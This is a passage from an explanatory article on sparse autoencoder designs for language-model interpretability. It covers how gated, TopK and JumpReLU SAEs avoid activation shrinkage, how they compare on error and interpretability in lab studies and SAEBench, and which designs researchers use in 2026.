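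## Why did gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders displace these fixes, and what survived?

Between April and July 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published three SAE designs that avoid shrinkage during training: the gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. These soon replaced the ReLU SAE and its fixes as the standard choices. Gated and TopK SAEs beat ProLU in a direct comparison, but the main comparisons did not include most of the other fixes. Later designs still use parts of those fixes, including the tanh penalty that Anthropic had abandoned.

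### How the three designs avoid shrinkage

A gated SAE applies its L1 penalty only to the gate, the path that determines whether a latent is active. In the one-latent case with c = 0.4, the penalty shrinks the gate's value for a concept of strength 5 to 4.8, but the latent is active as long as this value is positive. The separate magnitude path can still output the full 5.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 3, outputs of 5.1, 2.3, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2 become 5.1, 2.3, 1.2, 0 and 0. Training minimizes only squared error, so the loss has no penalty on activation size.

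A JumpReLU SAE combines learned thresholds with a penalty on the number of active latents, so firing strongly costs nothing extra.

### Which design has the lowest error?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The gated SAEs had a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, even when the baseline SAEs had 50% more latents. At many of the places tested, they needed half as many active latents to recover the same share of the downstream loss.

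In Gao and colleagues' comparison at 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs had a lower MSE than ReLU and ProLU SAEs at the same L0, and about the same MSE as gated SAEs. All the alternatives improved on ReLU, which supports Taggart's claim for ProLU. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK also had the lowest downstream loss at a given L0.

TopK's lead was larger in downstream loss than in MSE. It also grew with the size of the SAE, since at an L0 of 128, adding latents reduced the error faster for TopK than for ReLU. This mattered because labs were starting to train SAEs with millions of latents.

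Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs at three places in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than the gated SAEs did, and about as much as the TopK SAEs or slightly less. The team left out ProLU because Gao and colleagues had found it worse than gated and TopK SAEs. Most of the evidence against ProLU therefore comes from one comparison, run by a team that had developed a competing design.

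Each lab's newest design came first or tied for first in its own comparison, so the order among the three is less certain than their lead over the baseline. In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly at Anthropic, a third lab, replicated the improvement for gated and TopK SAEs and found the two about equal. If anything, their comparison favored the baseline, because they had put less work into optimizing the new designs and hadn't added the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to reduce dead latents.

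### Are the new latents as easy to interpret?

The tanh SAEs had also improved the trade-off between error and L0, so a better trade-off wasn't enough to justify a switch. Cunningham and Conerly scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated, on five-point scales, how consistently each latent's examples fit a pattern and how complex that pattern was, from a single token such as an opening parenthesis to a broad theme such as "feelings of togetherness". They found no discernible difference between the designs.

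They hid the examples with the weakest activations because those looked noticeably different in the gated and TopK SAEs and would have revealed which design was being rated. The ratings therefore don't cover the weak activations, which Riggs and Brinkmann had found hardest to interpret in ReLU SAEs. A few unintelligible latents could also have moved the averages considerably.

Cunningham and Conerly also scored 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs by how well a language model's explanations predicted their activations. A gated SAE and a TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as a baseline SAE with a lower L0 and a far higher error. Cunningham and Conerly noted that the task may be easier for gated and TopK SAEs because they have fewer weak activations to predict.

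The DeepMind studies reached similar conclusions. For the gated SAE paper, raters judged 342 latents on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, with "no" counting as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than baseline latents (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that gated latents are at least comparable.

For the JumpReLU paper, five raters judged 405 latents and found the three newer designs similarly interpretable. With 135 latents per design, they could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Together, these studies make a large loss of interpretability in typical latents unlikely, but they can't establish that the designs are equally interpretable.

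### Fixes missing from the comparisons

Gao and colleagues describe Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuned scales but don't plot results for them. The closest available comparison is the frozen baseline SAE with a learned rescaling and shift, which closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE. That test kept the decoder directions fixed, whereas Wright and Sharkey's best version retrained them.

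The comparisons also lack square-root SAEs and ReLU SAEs with a tanh penalty. ProLU may not have been tested in its strongest form, because Taggart's best design above an L0 of 25 combined ProLU with the square root.

In the chess and Othello experiments, p-annealing matched gated SAEs on coverage. A well-tuned concave penalty might also have come close to the newer designs on other measures, but a ReLU can't produce a jump, which limits what such a penalty can achieve.

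### Why researchers switched

The most obvious reason these autoencoders displaced the earlier fixes is that they scored better. *AbsTopK* (2025) explains the better scores mathematically by matching each activation function to the penalty for which it gives the best activation at every input strength, as in the one-latent case. ReLU matches the L1 penalty, while JumpReLU and TopK match L0, the quantity that researchers want to limit.

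This can't be the whole explanation, because ProLU is the same function as JumpReLU and still did worse than TopK. ProLU's training used a different gradient from JumpReLU's, and Taggart paired it with an L1 or square-root penalty instead of directly penalizing the number of active features. A good activation function evidently also needs a suitable training method.

TopK was also attractive because it lets researchers set L0 directly. A researcher who wants 50 active latents sets k to 50, instead of guessing an L1 coefficient, training an SAE, measuring its L0 and trying again. Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between trained SAEs to compare the other designs at an L0 of exactly 128.

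This advantage has since shrunk. A JumpReLU SAE can aim for a chosen L0 if its penalty is

λ · (L0/target − 1)²

which is zero only at the target. For ReLU SAEs, the researchers behind *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, used a controller that adjusts the L1 coefficient during training until the SAE reaches the target.

TopK's control also has drawbacks. Every token gets exactly k active latents, whether it contains two concepts or 200, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal. Their TopK SAEs also overfit to the k used in training, so the error gets substantially worse if a user later raises k well beyond that value. Training on two values of k at once fixes this but slightly worsens the error at the original k.

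Only fine-tuning has the drawback of needing a second training stage, since square-root, tanh and ProLU SAEs all train in one. That second stage added little compute compared with the original training run. A more serious drawback is that fine-tuning leaves the encoder directions as L1 shaped them.

The evidence on ease of tuning is mixed. TopK removes the L1 coefficient but needs an auxiliary loss, with its own settings, to prevent dead latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they used no countermeasures. JumpReLU adds an initial threshold and a window width, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the default values for these settings carried over reliably to other models and layers.

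The designs differ more clearly in training compute. Gated SAEs need an extra reconstruction at each training step, and TopK has to find the largest values on every token. JumpReLU needs neither, so training it takes about as much compute as training a ReLU SAE.

### What later designs kept

The JumpReLU SAE keeps ProLU's activation function, with a separate learned threshold for each latent. Gated SAEs include a learned scale for each latent, much like Wright and Sharkey's multiplier, but train it together with the rest of the SAE. Removing that scale made gated SAEs slightly worse.

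Raising a threshold after training also survived, in BatchTopK SAEs. During training, these SAEs keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe how researchers convert the trained SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with one global threshold, so that a latent's output on a token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

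The most surprising survivor is the tanh penalty. In January 2025, about a year after Anthropic had dropped it, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published a training recipe that combines it with the JumpReLU activation function. The sparsity term is the sum over all latents of

λ · tanh(c · fᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖)

where fᵢ is the latent's activation and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its decoder direction. Because the penalty includes this length, training no longer has to hold the decoder columns at length one.

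The recipe sets c to 4. The coefficient λ rises linearly from zero throughout training, with a final value of around 10 in one passage and a suggested default of 20 in another. The team scales the data so that activation vectors with n entries have an average length of √n, which lets the same λ work for language models of different sizes.

At these settings, the penalty almost counts the active latents, because the tanh term is 0.96 when an activation times its decoder length is 0.5, and 0.9993 when it is 1. In the one-latent case with λ = 20, silencing the latent removes a penalty of about 20 and adds g² to the squared error. The best output is therefore zero for strengths g below about 4.5, the square root of 20. For comparison, a vector with 4,096 entries has an average length of 64. Above that threshold, the slope of tanh is so close to zero that the penalty barely shrinks the activation.

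Used this way, tanh is a smooth approximation of L0, and JumpReLU supplies the jump that a ReLU could not, so the results of the earlier tanh SAEs are weak evidence about this version. But its penalty still levels off, so it does little to discourage dense latents.

Conerly and colleagues also let the straight-through gradient reach all the parameters. In the DeepMind version, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder learn from reconstruction error alone. Conerly and colleagues use a much wider window around the threshold, with a width of 2, compared with about 0.06 for DeepMind's setting if the vectors have 4,096 entries and the same scaling.

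Two further choices keep latents alive. The encoder biases start at values that make about 10,000 latents fire on each input, and a small extra penalty on latents that don't fire gives them a gradient. The SAE starts dense and becomes sparser throughout training as λ rises from zero. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic experiments, starting dense also worked better than starting too sparse.

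Conerly and colleagues say they had not extensively tested each of their choices separately, so the recipe isn't evidence that tanh works better than counting latents directly. Outside Anthropic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso followed the recipe to train their JumpReLU SAEs in August 2025.

### Do better scores make SAEs more useful?

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven SAE designs on eight tests, most of which measure more than reconstruction. They trained SAEs with up to 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and drew their main conclusions from the widest Gemma SAEs.

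BatchTopK SAEs had the highest loss recovered at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and ReLU SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested sets of latents, where a small set has to reconstruct the input by itself and larger sets add detail. Most designs performed about equally at an L0 between 100 and 500, but the p-annealed and ReLU SAEs still did worse.

The ReLU SAE did worse than the other designs on five of the eight tests:

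| Test | What it measures | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction | Worst |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent still fires when a more specific one applies | Worst |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as its language | Worst |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | Worst |
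| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one category leaves other categories intact | Worst |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes biology knowledge without other damage | Comparable |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent identifies a known concept | Best, but only above an L0 of 200 |

The eighth test, automated interpretability, is not among the five on which the ReLU SAE lost. The ReLU SAE's win on sparse probing means less than it seems, because most researchers use an L0 between 20 and 200 and scores on that test fall within a narrow range.

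In absorption, a latent for words starting with S may fire on 95% of them and miss the rest because more specific latents have taken over. This lowers L0, since one latent fires where two would otherwise be needed, so an SAE can have a good L0 and still mislead its users. P-annealed SAEs consistently beat gated SAEs on the test for absorption, although gated SAEs recovered more of the downstream loss. P-annealing, one of the early fixes, therefore did better on a practical measure than you would expect from its score on the usual plot.

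Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example of that mismatch. They came fifth on loss recovered at low L0, but first on five of the eight tests in the usual range of sparsity. Shrinkage can't explain their advantage over BatchTopK SAEs, because the Matryoshka SAEs in this comparison also use BatchTopK and neither design has an L1 penalty. SAEs that don't shrink activations still differ greatly in usefulness.

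Some of these results may not hold elsewhere. The advantage on spurious correlation removal disappeared on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model handling the tested concepts less well. Methods that don't use SAEs also beat every SAE on several tasks.

*SynthSAEBench* found a similar pattern on artificial data with known features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstructions, while JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were roughly equal in both respects.

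### Can a ReLU SAE do without L1?

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) removed the sparsity penalty and controlled how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias directly. Their method, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into ten equal groups. The target firing frequency steps down from 10% of tokens in the first group to 0.1% in the last, so that some latents can learn common concepts and others rare ones.

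Gradient descent trains everything except the encoder biases, using squared error alone. Every 50 steps, a separate rule updates the biases:

- If a latent fires more often than its group's target, the rule lowers its bias by a small fraction of its highest recent pre-activation.
- If it fires on fewer than one token in a million, the rule raises its bias.
- Otherwise, the bias stays the same.

The targets are therefore upper limits, and latents that fire less often are left alone unless they are nearly dead. The rule also keeps every bias between −1 and 0, which lets a few latents exceed their target if they represent a very common concept.

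The method works with a ReLU in principle, and dropping L1 removes the direct incentive to shrink activations. But the negative biases would still lower every activation that gets through, which is the problem Taggart designed ProLU to avoid. Each latent's learned output scale can only partly correct this.

In their main experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, Chen and colleagues used the JumpReLU activation function for every method they compared, to get the best performance. The results therefore don't show that a plain ReLU SAE can compete. The L1 method also used JumpReLU, so it isn't the baseline SAE.

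Group bias adaptation had a lower error than the L1 method at the same L0 and about the same error as TopK. The comparison involved unusually dense SAEs, and the TopK SAE with a similar error had 300 active latents per token. Performance hardly depended on the exact targets, as long as there were at least ten groups and the highest target was not too low. A version with one group provably recovers the true features under certain assumptions about the data, but the proof doesn't cover real language models.

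The L1 method did well on one measure, consistency across training runs. Chen and colleagues trained each SAE three times from different random starting points and checked whether similar latents appeared every time. L1 was more consistent than TopK in all four cases and more consistent than group bias adaptation in three. Each case covers only the most strongly or most selectively active latents, about 200 or 33 out of 66,000, so the result may not apply to the rest.

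### What researchers train in 2026

JumpReLU and BatchTopK are now the usual choices. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty as its main method. The paper cites a slight Pareto improvement over gated and TopK SAEs and the strong performance of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of JumpReLU SAEs.

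The ReLU SAE remains a common reference point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests it alongside BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) re-examines all 252 SAEs from SAEBench, including the ReLU and p-annealed ones.

Some researchers still use the original design for applied work. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) trains a separate ReLU SAE for each query attention head, with an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length one. It also penalizes the squared encoder biases, which discourages large negative biases, but the L1 penalty can still shrink activations through the encoder directions.
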